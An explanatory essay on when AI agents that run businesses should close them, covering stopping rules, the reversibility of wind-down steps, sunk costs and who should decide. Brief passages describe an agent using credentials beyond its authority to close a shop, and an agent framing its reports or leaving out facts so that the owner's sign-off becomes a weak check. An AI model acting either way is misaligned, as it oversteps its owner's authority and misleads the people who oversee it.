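# When AI Agents Should Close Down an Enterprise, and Who Should Decide

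## The decision to close an enterprise

Owners and managers have usually decided when to end a business, project or computer system. That decision can now fall to an AI agent that runs an enterprise from day to day, and developers have already put such agents in charge of real shops. Suppose an agent runs a small online shop for its owner, and the shop has sold little for months. The agent can keep the shop open, pause it, close it permanently, or ask the owner. It has data on only a few dozen sales, which is too little to tell whether the shop is failing or just having a slow season.

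A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that uses tools in a loop, observing each result and choosing the next step. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from first step to last. It may take minutes on a test task and could last a year for the shop.

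Closing an enterprise involves a wind-down, which means ending its operations, disposing of its assets and settling its debts. The owner might have given the agent a stopping rule, which sets out in advance what evidence should lead it to close the enterprise, such as "close after six loss-making months in a row". Without one, the agent has to decide again each month whether to close.

The agent weighs going on against the closing value, which is what is left for the owner after the shop has closed, sold its assets and paid its debts. This is usually well below what the owner put in. Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* collected the estimates of sale value that US companies must file in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a procedure in which a firm keeps trading while it reorganises. In the average industry, unsold stock would fetch about 45% of its value in the accounts. In miscellaneous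 retail the figure was 55%. The sale costs another 5 to 10% of the proceeds. These were mostly large listed companies, so the numbers are a rough guide at best for a small shop. Suppose the shop holds stock that cost £10,000 and owes its suppliers £2,000. At 55% the stock brings in £5,500 and the sale costs about £500, so the closing value is about £3,000.

The shop's name and customer list probably add very little to that. Kermani and Ma put the average recovery on intangible assets at 25% of book value. But Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, found that the proceeds included brands and customer lists that firms had built themselves, while the book value counted mainly those they had bought. When Payne-Mann and Sloan added an estimate of what firms had spent building their own, the average recovery fell below 3%.

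Roughly half of the £10,000 is therefore a sunk cost, past spending that no present choice can recover, so it should not affect the comparison between closing the shop and keeping it open. People who let it do so show the sunk-cost effect, a greater tendency to continue because of past spending when future prospects are equal. Zhai and colleagues also treat the computing and hours an agent has already used as sunk costs, and leave both out when they work out how far the agent should backtrack.

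### Two errors, one of them hard to see

An agent quits prematurely if it stops when continuing has the higher expected value, and over-persists if it continues when stopping does. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and the mathematics of stopping turns the comparison into exact rules. Whether the agent made either error depends on what it could have known at the time. If it closes a shop in March, the closure is not premature merely because a celebrity would have praised the goods in April.

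Closing an enterprise too late is easier to detect than closing it too early. An agent that persists too long runs up losses that the owner can see in the accounts. If an agent closes a shop too early, the owner can't see the sales it would have made, so they can't tell whether the shop would have earned nothing anyway.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general pattern the hot stove effect. A learner who wrongly thinks well of an option keeps trying it and finds out. A learner who wrongly thinks badly of it stays away, and the mistake survives. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, put numbers on a milder version, in which a bad start leads only to less sampling. The option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner draws $k$ payoffs, then $h$ more if their average is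 positive or $l$ more if it is negative, and finally averages everything. The expected result is

$$\text{expected average} = -\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)$$

If learners take two first draws, then ten more after a good start or one more after a bad start, and $\sigma = 1$, the formula gives an expected average of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because ten more draws dilute a lucky start much more than one more draw dilutes an unlucky one. Closing the shop is the extreme case, since no draws follow the bad ones. Setting $l = 0$ in the formula gives about −0.24.

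More careful reasoning helps only partly. Denrell also considered learners who update by Bayes' rule and so allow for how little they have seen. Their beliefs are right on average, but when good impressions lead to more sampling, most of them end up with too low an opinion, while a minority end up with a much higher one that balances the average.

An owner who grades agents by their visible mistakes will notice when they keep a shop open too long but miss when they close one too soon, and so may end up favouring agents that quit early. Detecting premature closures requires a comparison, such as similar shops that stayed open or a simulation that can continue past the closing date.

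### The steps of a wind-down

An instruction to "close the shop" covers several actions. If the shop has an employee, a rented storeroom and a company behind it, someone has to stop trading, dismiss the employee, end the lease, sell the stock, delete the data and dissolve the company. How much harm a mistaken closure does depends on how many of these steps the agent has taken and whether they can be reversed.

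Zhai and colleagues sort actions by whether and how they can be undone. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, an agent that creates a file can delete it. A compensable action cannot be erased, but a further action, such as refunding a customer, can make up for the harm. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, has effects that nobody can undo without prohibitive expense or effort, if at all.

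Few steps in closing a business meet the three conditions for exact reversal in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026). A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the power to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

| Step | Class | What taking it back would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop trading | Mostly reversible, for a time | Reopening the shop and winning back customers |
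| Dismiss staff | Compensable at best | The employee's consent, or a new hire |
| End the lease | Compensable at best | New premises, or a fresh deal with the landlord |
| Sell the stock | Compensable | Buying it again at full price |
| Delete the data | Irreversible without a copy | A backup that somebody made beforehand |
| Dissolve the company | Compensable, within limits | A court order |

Stopping trade is the gentlest step. Shopify, a company that hosts online shops, guarantees that it will keep a deactivated shop's information for two years, and within that time the owner can reopen without rebuilding. Shopify immediately uninstalls the shop's apps and disconnects its custom web address, which the owner has to reconnect later. Buyers can still dispute old card payments, and the owner can contest those disputes only by reactivating the shop. Pausing a shop is milder than deactivating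 it. The owner pays a reduced monthly fee and, according to a forum reply to serhii3221 in *How can I pause my store and retain all data?*, customers can look at the products but not buy them.

Notices to other people are harder to take back. In British employment law, an employer who has given notice of dismissal cannot withdraw it alone. An Employment Appeal Tribunal judgment on BAILII, a free database of case law, traces this rule to a 1959 case. Leases work in much the same way. A tenant with the right to leave early serves a break notice, and according to Estates Gazette, a property journal, a court would probably not let one side withdraw it, because the other side may already have acted on it. For instance, a tenant who has received a break notice from the landlord may have signed for new premises and would face double rent. It is less clear whether landlord and tenant can cancel the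 notice together. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) says they cannot, while Estates Gazette treats an agreed withdrawal differently. Either way, the agent cannot undo the notice by itself.

There are more ways to undo the dissolution of a company than the deletion of a customer file, even though dissolution looks more final. *Strike off, dissolution and restoration*, the UK government's guidance on removing a company from the register, requires that the company has not traded for three months before it applies. In that time it may sell its old delivery van but not its goods. The registrar then publishes a notice and waits at least two months for objections, so at least five months pass between the company's last sale of goods and its dissolution. Until then the directors can withdraw the application. After dissolution, any remaining assets, including the bank balance, pass to the Crown. A court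 can still restore the company, generally for up to six years, and the law then treats it as if it had never been dissolved. But restoration fails Waghmare and Sufi's test, because it needs a judge and another company may have taken the name in the meantime.

Shopify allows an owner to have customers' personal information deleted before the two years are up, and once it has deleted the shop's data, nobody can reactivate the shop. An agent that has all the data deleted on the first day would therefore lose what made reopening easy.

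So the order of the steps matters. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner or a more capable model cannot reduce the damage from an irreversible action once an agent has taken it. Redesigning the tools or postponing the irreversible steps can help. For the shop, that means pausing first, giving notices only when the decision is firm, and deleting data last. But the agent cannot postpone everything, because the Crown gets any stock left unsold when the company dissolves. Even compensable actions can do harm because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, people can suffer serious harm before compensation arrives. If the shop dismisses an employee by mistake and rehires them two months later, the employee has still gone two months without pay.

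### Carrying on is not a neutral choice

An agent in doubt has some reason to carry on, since it can still wind the business down next month. Keeping later choices open has a value of its own, called option value, and closing for good gives most of it up. A running business can also be worth far more than its parts. Kermani and Ma found that the median company in their bankruptcy sample was worth about twice as much in operation as in liquidation. But they drew that sample from companies that emerged from Chapter 11, which leaves out many of the hopeless cases, so we can infer little from the ratio about a shop with hardly any customers.

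Keeping the shop open also has effects that nobody can reverse. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows. If the shop loses £400 a month on rent and fees, six more months cost £2,400, most of the £3,000 that closing now would leave. The stock also loses value as it ages, at a rate that depends on the goods. In Kermani and Ma's data, restaurants, whose stock is mainly fresh food, would recover only 15% of its book value. A pause slows the spending but does not stop it, because the shop still owes rent, and it earns nothing in the meantime.

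Waiting can even rule out the cheaper ways of closing. According to *Strike off your limited company from the Companies Register*, another UK government page, a company can use the simple procedure only if it does not face liquidation and has no formal agreement with its creditors. A shop that carries on until it cannot pay its suppliers can no longer use that procedure, and the suppliers bear part of the loss. The agent is therefore choosing between two sets of irreversible effects, so a rule of "never do anything irreversible" cannot settle the choice.

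### Recommending, deciding and carrying out

Closing an enterprise involves three separate powers that an agent may hold: recommending closure, deciding on it, and carrying it out. An owner can grant any one of these without the others.

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring. In these terms, recommending a closure is initiation, deciding on it is ratification, and carrying it out is implementation. In a small firm, one person often does all four and also bears any loss. An AI agent changes that arrangement, because it may know the business best while the owner's money is at stake.

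*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of AI risk, observes that permission to act directly can remove the chance for anyone to review a decision first, and that a system's technical access may exceed its authority. For example, Shopify asks for the owner's login and password before it deactivates a shop. An agent that holds those credentials can close the shop even if the owner did not mean to allow it.

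An agent that only recommends closing an enterprise can still influence the decision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agent actions by how hard they are to undo, and lists recommendations as fully reversible but payments and regulatory filings as irreversible. A recommendation can be withdrawn, but its influence may be harder to undo. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers keep formal sign-off, meaning that an authorised human must approve an action before anyone carries it out. If the agent reports six bad months and leaves out that the goods sell mainly at Christmas, the owner's approval is a weak safeguard against a mistaken closure.

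The decision to close can also be made in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions often approve rules in advance instead of each separate action, such as "recommend but do not approve". The shop's owner could let the agent pause sales on its own but require sign-off before it serves a notice or deletes data. The owner could go further and approve a stopping rule, so that the agent only has to judge whether the rule's conditions hold and act.

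Several kinds of evidence help show how well closure decisions work. Theory can show when stopping is best and who should decide, given its assumptions. Controlled experiments on people and on language models can isolate a single cause, such as past spending, though in artificial settings. Records of agents' runs and of AI-run businesses are closer to real business conditions, but they rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Incident reports prove that a failure can occur but provide little evidence of how often it does. Laws and developers' rules show which closures already require a human's approval, but not whether that approval works.

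## When stopping is the best choice: theory

The best time to close an enterprise depends on what information it produces about how it is doing. Some projects produce none until they succeed. Others, such as the small online shop, produce monthly sales figures that vary largely by chance. Statisticians and economists have worked out when to stop in each case, and how the answer changes when closing is final. They still disagree about whether money already spent should ever affect the decision.

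### Projects that are silent until they succeed

Suppose an agent runs a small software project that can succeed only by licensing its product to a manufacturer. If the project is good, a deal comes at a random time, at an average rate of one every ten months. If the project is bad, a deal never comes. Until a deal comes, good and bad projects look the same. The deal is a breakthrough, meaning a rare success that shows the project is good.

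*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses this situation as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality. One of its examples is a new drug that is either highly effective or little better than a placebo. In the model, a good option keeps producing rewards after its first success. The mathematics is easier with a single breakthrough and no discounting, meaning that a dollar next year counts as much as a dollar today.

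Let $L$ be the monthly rate of breakthroughs in a good project, $B$ what the project is worth once it has one, $c$ the monthly running cost and $S$ the closing value. The agent's belief $p$ is the probability it gives to the project being good. Silence lowers $p$, because a good project would have had some chance of succeeding by now. If the belief starts at $p_0$, Bayes' rule gives the odds after $t$ silent months:

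$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-Lt}$$

Now let the agent carry on for a very short time $dt$ and then close. Carrying on costs $c\,dt$. With probability $pL\,dt$ the breakthrough comes in that time, and the owner has $B$ instead of $S$. Going on is worthwhile while $pL(B-S)$ exceeds $c$, so the agent should close when its belief falls to

$$p^*=\frac{c}{L(B-S)}$$

This is the belief threshold. Looking only one moment ahead is enough because silence can only lower the belief, so once the next month is not worth its cost, no later month will be either.

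Suppose a breakthrough makes the project worth 200,000 dollars, the closing value is 20,000 dollars, and running the project costs 6,000 dollars a month. With $L=0.1$, the threshold is 6,000 divided by 18,000, or one third. An agent with an initial belief of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, and the odds at the threshold are 0.5. The odds fall to a third of their initial value after $\ln 3/0.1$, or about 11, months without a breakthrough.

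A good project has a two-thirds chance of a breakthrough within 11 months, so the agent closes a third of all good projects. This is still the right choice. Suppose there are 100 such projects, 60 good and 40 bad. Within 11 months, 40 of the good ones succeed. The agent closes the remaining 60, of which 20 are good, but it can't tell which 20. Running all 60 for another month would cost nearly 360,000 dollars, while the roughly two successes expected that month would add about 340,000 dollars. The expected loss would be larger the month after.

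More patience would save some good projects but earn less overall. If the agent waited 22 months, it would close only a ninth of the good projects, but the average result per project would fall from about 41,600 dollars to about 31,300, because every bad project would run up another 11 months of costs. Closing on the first day yields 20,000. Keller and colleagues call abandoning a good option a "mistake", but they mean a mistake in hindsight. The agent has not quit prematurely, because the expected value of going on was no higher than that of stopping when it stopped.

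The rule is only as good as the numbers that go into it, and some of them matter a lot:

| Change to the example | Belief threshold | Silent months before closing | Good projects closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 11 | 33% |
| Starting belief 0.8 | 33% | 21 | 13% |
| Starting belief 0.4 | 33% | 3 | 75% |
| Running cost 3,000 dollars a month | 17% | 20 | 13% |
| Success rate 0.2 a month | 17% | 10 | 13% |
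| Success rate 0.05 a month | 67% | 0 | 100% |

The starting belief is probably the hardest of these to get right. The agent cannot tell from the silent months whether 0.6 or 0.8 was the right place to begin, so it has to take the figure from records of similar projects or from the owner, who may be too hopeful. In the last row, the agent should close at once, although slow results might seem to call for more patience. Even a good project there succeeds only once in 20 months, so finding out whether the project is good costs more than it is worth.

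The value of $B$ also needs care. It has to include everything that a breakthrough makes possible, not just the first payment. In the fuller model of Keller and colleagues, a good option pays an average sum $h$ at each success and so earns $g=Lh$ a month, the safe option earns $s$ a month, and the player discounts the future at rate $r$. Their threshold for a single player can take the form

$$p^*=\frac{s}{L\left[h+(g-s)/r\right]}$$

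This formula has the same structure as the simple rule. The numerator is what one more month costs, which is the safe income the player gives up, and the denominator is the success rate times the value of a breakthrough. The term $(g-s)/r$ is the extra income from all later months. Suppose a good option earns three times as much as the safe one, successes come every ten months on average, and the discount rate is 1% a month. The player should then continue until the belief falls to about 4%, while a player who looks only at immediate income would stop at 33%. An agent that counts only the profit on its first sale as $B$ makes the same mistake and closes far too early.

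An owner with several ventures that are either all good or all bad should be even more patient, because one success shows that all of them are good. With five ventures and the same figures, the best threshold for the group is about 1%. But if the five ventures have separate owners who watch one another's results, each owner has a reason to let the others pay for the experiment. Keller and colleagues found that in the equilibrium where all the owners behave alike, each stops at 4%, the threshold for a lone owner with one venture, however many owners there are.

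### Businesses with noisy sales

In the breakthrough model, one success proves that the enterprise is worth continuing. A shop that makes four sales one month and thirteen the next never gets such proof. Abraham Wald devised a method for cases like this, described in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945). The investigator first decides what risk of each wrong choice is acceptable, then keeps adding observations until the evidence is strong enough to choose between the two courses of action.

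Suppose the shop breaks even at nine sales a month, and the agent is testing whether its long-run average is ten, a small profit, or eight, a small loss. Monthly sales have a standard deviation of six, so they typically land about six away from the average. The agent accepts a 5% risk of error each way. Each month it calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sales so far would be if the average were ten than if it were eight. It stops the test when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, because 19 to 1 is 95% against 5%.

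For normally distributed sales this comes down to simple bookkeeping. The logarithm of the ratio grows each month by $(x-9)/18$, where $x$ is that month's sales. The agent therefore keeps a running total of sales minus nine and stops when

$$\left|\sum_i (x_i-9)\right| \ge 18\ln 19 \approx 53$$

A total of +53 means "keep the shop" and −53 means "close it". If the true average is eight, the total falls by an average of one a month. It ends at −53 in 95% of cases and at +53 in the other 5%, so the average final total is about −48, which takes about 48 months to reach. This estimate doesn't include the small amount by which the total usually passes the line in the last month.

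A test that fixed its length in advance would need about 97 months of data, roughly twice the four years that the sequential test needs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average. So even a more capable agent cannot, on average, reach an answer faster from the same monthly totals at the same error rates. To decide sooner, it needs other evidence, such as how many visitors leave without buying or how many customers return.

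The agent can also accept a higher risk of error. If each sale brings in £50, a shop that averages eight sales loses £50 a month, or about £2,400 over an average test, which is most of the £3,000 closing value in the earlier example. With a 20% risk of error each way, the agent stops at a ratio of 4 to 1, which takes about 15 months and costs £750. The usual 5% is a scientific convention, but the right error rates depend on what a wrongful closure and a late one would each cost the owner.

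The size of the gap matters even more, because the time needed falls with its square. Serious failures therefore show up quickly, and telling an average of ten from an average of four takes only about five months. Slight failures take years to detect, but they also cost little each month. The test is slowest for a shop that averages exactly nine sales, where the total has no tendency to rise or fall. It then lasts about 78 months, but neither answer does the owner much harm.

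Simple stopping rules can do much worse. Take the rule "close after six loss-making months in a row", applied to the same shop. With an average of eight sales, the shop makes a loss in about 57% of months, but the rule keeps it open for about 68 months on average, more than five years, because a single good month resets the count, however bad the months around it were. The rule is very safe for a profitable shop, which would trigger it only once in about 22 years.

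A running total can also serve as a standing alarm. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the method to doctors' results and found it could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before the authorities did. An owner could write such an alarm into an agent's instructions, and developers can also train a model to stop.

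The test assumes that the average holds steady, so a shop that sells mainly at Christmas will look like a failure by October. The agent has to compare each month's sales with what a healthy shop would sell in that month, but a new shop has no past sales from which to estimate this.

### When closing is final

Both stopping rules keep the closing value fixed while the agent waits. In practice it may fall, and the agent cannot undo a closure. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) studied a similar choice, asking when to allow an irreversible development such as building on wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the model in two periods. The owner first chooses whether to preserve or develop the land. Only an owner who preserves it can choose again in the second period, after learning what development would be worth. For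 the shop, closing takes the place of development.

Suppose that closing a business now yields 20, in thousands of dollars. Staying open for one more period costs 10 and reveals what the business is worth, which is 60 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. An agent that commits itself to staying, whatever the news, can expect

$$0.4\times 60-10=14$$

That is less than 20, so closing looks better. But the agent can also stay for one period and then decide. If the news is good it keeps the business, and if the news is bad it closes and collects the 20:

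$$0.4\times 60+0.6\times 20-10=26$$

The option value is 12, the difference between 26 and 14. It comes entirely from being able to close after bad news. Analysts leave it out when they replace an uncertain future with its average. They subtract the cost of 10 from the average value of 24 and get a misleading 14. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this.

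Closing now can be the best choice even when the option value is positive. Suppose the closing value falls to 8 if the agent waits, perhaps because the stock is going out of fashion. Waiting then yields 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 8 − 10 = 18.8, which is less than closing now yields, but the option value is still 4.8. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found that a critic of the theory had mistaken the option value for the net benefit of waiting. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility does not rule out an action. It lowers the benefits of acting, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

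In general, let $k$ be the cost of waiting, $q$ the chance of good news, $V$ the value of the business if the news is good, and $S'$ the closing value after waiting. If the agent would close on bad news, it should wait when

$$qV+(1-q)S'-k>S$$

The table changes one thing at a time in the example.

| Case | Staying one period, then choosing | Closing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 26 | 20 | Wait |
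| No news arrives | 14 | 20 | Close |
| Waiting costs 17 | 19 | 20 | Close |
| Closing value falls to 8 | 18.8 | 20 | Close |

Irreversibility favours delay only if useful news will arrive and waiting costs little enough. In this example, closing now becomes the better choice if waiting costs more than 16 or the closing value falls below 10. The OECD likewise lists a chance to learn as necessary, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The news must also be able to change the decision. If the business were worth at least 30 even in the bad case, the agent would keep it whatever it learned, and the option value would be zero.

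An agent can also err in the other direction by counting the option value twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic that option value is a result of a proper analysis, not an input to it. The figure of 18.8 already includes the chance to close later. If the agent added another 4.8 "for flexibility", it would get 23.6 and wrongly stay open. Likewise, the breakthrough model's threshold of one third already allows for closing at any later time.

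Whether a pause is enough depends partly on where the news comes from. Fisher and Hanemann separate news that arrives independently of a project from news that only the project itself can produce. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone developing the land, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. An agent that is waiting for a court ruling or a competitor's decision can pause the shop and save most of the running costs. If it wants to know whether customers like a new product, it has to keep selling, because during a pause it would still spend money but learn nothing about what customers think.

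Even then, the agent may not need to keep the whole business open to find out. An oil company drills a few exploratory wells before it builds a full field, and a shop can test one product line after closing the rest. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the standard conclusions need changing when the choice is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. An agent that considers only staying fully open or closing completely may therefore miss the best plan.

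#### How far revenue should fall

In many businesses, revenue rises and falls continually, and the agent could close at any time. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm whose selling price follows a random path. Dixit found that when the price drops below the firm's running cost, the firm should accept losses for a while in case the price recovers. It should also wait for a price well above its costs before it enters the market. At prices between the closing and entry levels, the firm should stay as it is, whether open or closed.

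A stripped-down version, in which a closed business can never reopen, gives a formula for the exit point. Let $w$ be the yearly running cost, $r$ the interest rate, $S$ the closing value and $\sigma$ the yearly volatility of revenue, which has no upward or downward trend. The owner should close when yearly revenue falls to

$$P^*=\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,(w+rS),\qquad \beta=\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}-\frac12$$

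The ordinary break-even point is $w+rS$, the running cost plus the interest the owner could earn on the closing value. With interest at 5% and volatility at 10%, the owner should stay open until revenue falls to 73% of break-even. At 20% volatility, the threshold is 54%. The threshold is lower when revenue is more volatile because the chance of a large recovery is better, while the owner can still cut off the losses by closing.

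An agent should be careful with results like these, because it could use them to justify almost any amount of persistence. The formula assumes that the agent always sees the true state of the business, that the owner can cover the losses however long they last, and that the closing value does not shrink in the meantime. The small shop meets none of these conditions. Its sales figures are mostly noise, six months of losses would use up most of its closing value, and that value falls as its stock ages. If revenue is also trending downwards, the owner should close at a higher level than the formula gives.

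### Whether past spending should count

By the time the agent closes the software project, it has spent about 66,000 dollars. The formula for the threshold does not include that sum. The standard argument for leaving it out is that the money is gone whether the agent closes or carries on, so it lowers both results by the same amount and cannot affect which is higher. Arkes and Blumer, whose 1985 experiments are the classic evidence of the sunk-cost effect, wrote that sunk costs "are irrelevant to current decisions".

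McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, accept that textbooks teach ignoring sunk costs as a basic principle, but argue that people are often right to consider past spending because it can carry information, affect a reputation, or use up limited money and time. The standard argument still holds when everything else is equal, but in their view other things are seldom equal, because past spending usually comes with changes in future prospects.

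#### Information

The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a 2007 draft of the paper by McAfee and colleagues. According to the draft, if nobody knows how much a project will need, the amount already invested in it helps predict how much more it will take. The only exception is when the chance of finishing in the next period is exactly constant. The draft adds that a larger investment usually means success is closer.

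Whether time already spent is a reason to continue depends on the project. Suppose the agent is moving the shop's records to a new system, and the job is equally likely to take any whole number of months from one to ten. The chance of finishing in the next month is 10% at the start and 25% after six months without finishing, so the time already spent is a reason to carry on. For the software project, the chance of a breakthrough in the next month falls from 5.7% at the start to 3.2% after 11 months without one, because the lack of a breakthrough suggests that the project is bad. Those 11 months are therefore an argument for closing it.

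A biological example in the same essay shows the difference between past investment and future need. Robert Trivers suggested in 1972 that parents favour the offspring in which they have invested more. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that an older offspring is the better prospect because it needs less additional care. A half-finished project can deserve priority for the same reason, and the agent can judge this from the remaining cost alone.

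According to the 2007 draft, a very large loss suggests that the project's results vary widely, which raises the value of keeping the option open. The exit formula reflects this, since its closing point falls as volatility rises. But a large loss is also evidence that the average result is poor, and the agent has to weigh these two implications against each other.

The argument from information clearly applies to software agents, although the money already spent is a crude measure of what they need to know. An agent can usually look up which steps it has finished and which tests have failed. Once it has used that evidence, the amount spent adds little information.

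The exception is an agent that has lost its records. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) proposes that sunk-cost behaviour arises from limited memory. Someone who has forgotten why they began a project can still see what they paid for it, and a high price suggests that the forecast was good, since otherwise they would not have paid. Language-model agents are in this position whenever they start a new session without their earlier notes. An agent that finds a 50,000-dollar payment for equipment in the accounts can reasonably infer that somebody expected to earn it back. It should not infer much more, because the forecast may have been wrong, and spending on unplanned overruns is no evidence of a good forecast. Saving the original forecast and its reasons would give the agent better evidence than the payment.

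#### Reputation

A firm that is known to finish what it starts may get better terms from suppliers and partners. Abandoning an expensive project in public can damage that reputation, and the damage counts in the decision like any other future loss. It matters only if other people see the closure and remember it, and the owner deals with them again. An owner who closes their only shop and retires therefore has less reputation to protect than one who still has ten other shops.

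The reputation that matters here is the owner's, so an agent that keeps a shop open to avoid looking inconsistent is spending the owner's money without benefiting the owner. There may be an exception if the same model runs many shops, because suppliers could learn how readily it gives up, and a record of persisting might then help all the owners.

#### Limited money and time

Constraints apply more directly to software agents, since many work with a fixed allowance of computing time or money. Suppose an agent starts with 100 hours of computing time and has used 70 on a project that is worth 60 and needs 20 more hours. It then discovers another project that is worth 80 and would take 50 hours. It has only 30 hours left, so it should finish the first project. If it had used only 40 hours and the first project still needed 50, it would have had 60 hours left and should have switched.

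The right choice in this example depends on the time that remains. If the owner grants another 20 hours, the agent that had 30 left now has 50, and it should switch to the better project even though it has spent no more on the old one. Similarly, according to the 2007 draft, people with less time ahead of them have less time to make up for what they lose by trying something new, so they have more reason to stay with what they have.

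A tight budget can also be a reason to stop. If past overspending has left only two months of money for a job that needs four more months, and the job is worth nothing unfinished, the agent should close it now.

#### Other reasons to persist

Persistence may also make up for other faults. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* imagines a program that overestimates new projects. It ignores sunk costs and always switches to whatever looks best, so it never finishes anything. Some reluctance to abandon projects would help, but lowering its forecasts for new projects would work better, because reluctance would also make it continue failing ones.

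Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie offer a more recent defence in *Psychological Review*. As the business school IESE summarises it, people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, and sticking to an earlier choice can then be a rational way to stay consistent. An agent could face this problem if the owner never said how to weigh profit against an employee's job. If the agent has no clear reason to prefer either plan, keeping to the present one at least avoids the expense of switching back and forth. This defence does not apply once one plan is clearly better by the owner's standards.

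A software agent therefore has good reason to consider its past spending when it can learn something new from it about the work ahead, the owner's reputation or the remaining budget. To show that an agent or a person is making a real sunk-cost error, an experimenter has to change the amount already spent while keeping those three things the same.

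## Who should hold the decision: theory

An agent that runs a shop every day usually has more information about the shop's prospects than the owner does, which is a reason to let the agent decide when to close. But the agent's goals may differ slightly from the owner's, or the agent may be wrong. Economists have mainly studied the risk of differing goals, and they find that the best arrangement depends on whether the agent tends to close the shop too late or too early.

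### Advice from a biased agent

*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) models an owner who must choose when to take an irreversible step and relies on a better-informed agent. In one example, a chief executive is considering when to shut a plant in a struggling region. The plant's manager knows its prospects better but may want to delay closing it, because closure would force the manager to move.

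The main model uses an investment, such as drilling an oil well. Drilling costs $I$ and brings in $\theta X$, where $X$ is the oil price, which everyone can see, and $\theta$ is the amount of oil, which only the agent knows. The owner gets $\theta X-I$ from drilling and the agent gets $\theta X-I+b$. The bias $b$ is positive if the agent wants to drill earlier than the owner and negative if it wants to drill later. With $I=1$ and $b=-0.25$, the agent waits for a price 25% higher than the owner would. The owner knows the bias but cannot pay the agent to ignore it or make a binding promise to follow the agent's advice. The main results also hold for closing a plant.

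The paper includes a simpler example, restated here for the shop. Suppose the best time to close is equally likely to fall anywhere between month 12 and month 24, and only the agent knows when. The owner's loss grows with the square of the error in timing.

First, suppose the agent prefers to close a month and a half late. It stays silent until the date it prefers, then advises closing. The owner can work out that the best date passed six weeks ago, but closes at once because more waiting would only make things worse. The agent knows this, so it has no reason to lie. The owner also learns from the agent's silence, since each month without advice rules out some of the earlier dates. By the middle of month 23, the owner has learned nearly everything useful the agent could tell, and closes without waiting any longer.

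Now suppose the agent prefers to close six weeks earlier than the owner does. If it advised closing on its preferred date, the owner would add six weeks and wait. The agent would then have a reason to name an even earlier date, and the owner would stop trusting exact dates. The agent can credibly convey only a rough "sooner" or "later".

The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in the closing date, in months, for each way of deciding.

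| Who decides | Agent prefers to close 1.5 months late | Agent prefers to close 1.5 months early |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, without advice | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Owner, on the agent's advice | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Agent, with no limits | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent, within limits on the date | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the agent is biased toward closing late, the owner loses nothing by keeping the decision and listening to the agent's advice. If the agent is biased toward closing early, the owner does better to hand over the decision, as long as the bias is small. In this example, handing it to an agent that wants to close more than about three and a half months early is worse than deciding without advice. Horner and Skrzypacz, in a survey of models of learning, show that in an example of this kind an agent with an early bias conveys no more through continual updates than through a single report at the start, unless the owner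 also takes part in the conversation or the two use some random device.

In the 2015 version of the paper, Grenadier and colleagues concluded that it is never optimal to delegate decisions such as plant closures, while it may be optimal to delegate product launches. That conclusion depends on managers wanting to keep their plants open. If an AI agent tends to close an enterprise too soon, it can be optimal under the same theory to let the agent decide. An owner therefore needs to know whether an agent tends to close too soon or too late before using the result.

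The owner can also improve the advice by having another source of information. When Grenadier and colleagues gave the owner some chance of learning the truth independently, an agent with a late bias spoke up sooner, because it had less to gain from holding out. An owner who can read the shop's accounts directly would learn from them and would also get earlier advice from such an agent.

### A deadline that moves

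The last row of the table shows that an owner can do well by delegating within limits. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) derives the best limits for an agent that wants to continue longer than the owner does. The setting resembles the software project that gives no signal until it succeeds. The agent starts with a better idea of the project's chances than the owner has, but it also values success more highly, perhaps because success would help its career.

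Guo found that the best rule is a deadline if the spread of the agent's possible beliefs meets a certain condition. The agent may close the project at any time before the deadline but must stop once it arrives.

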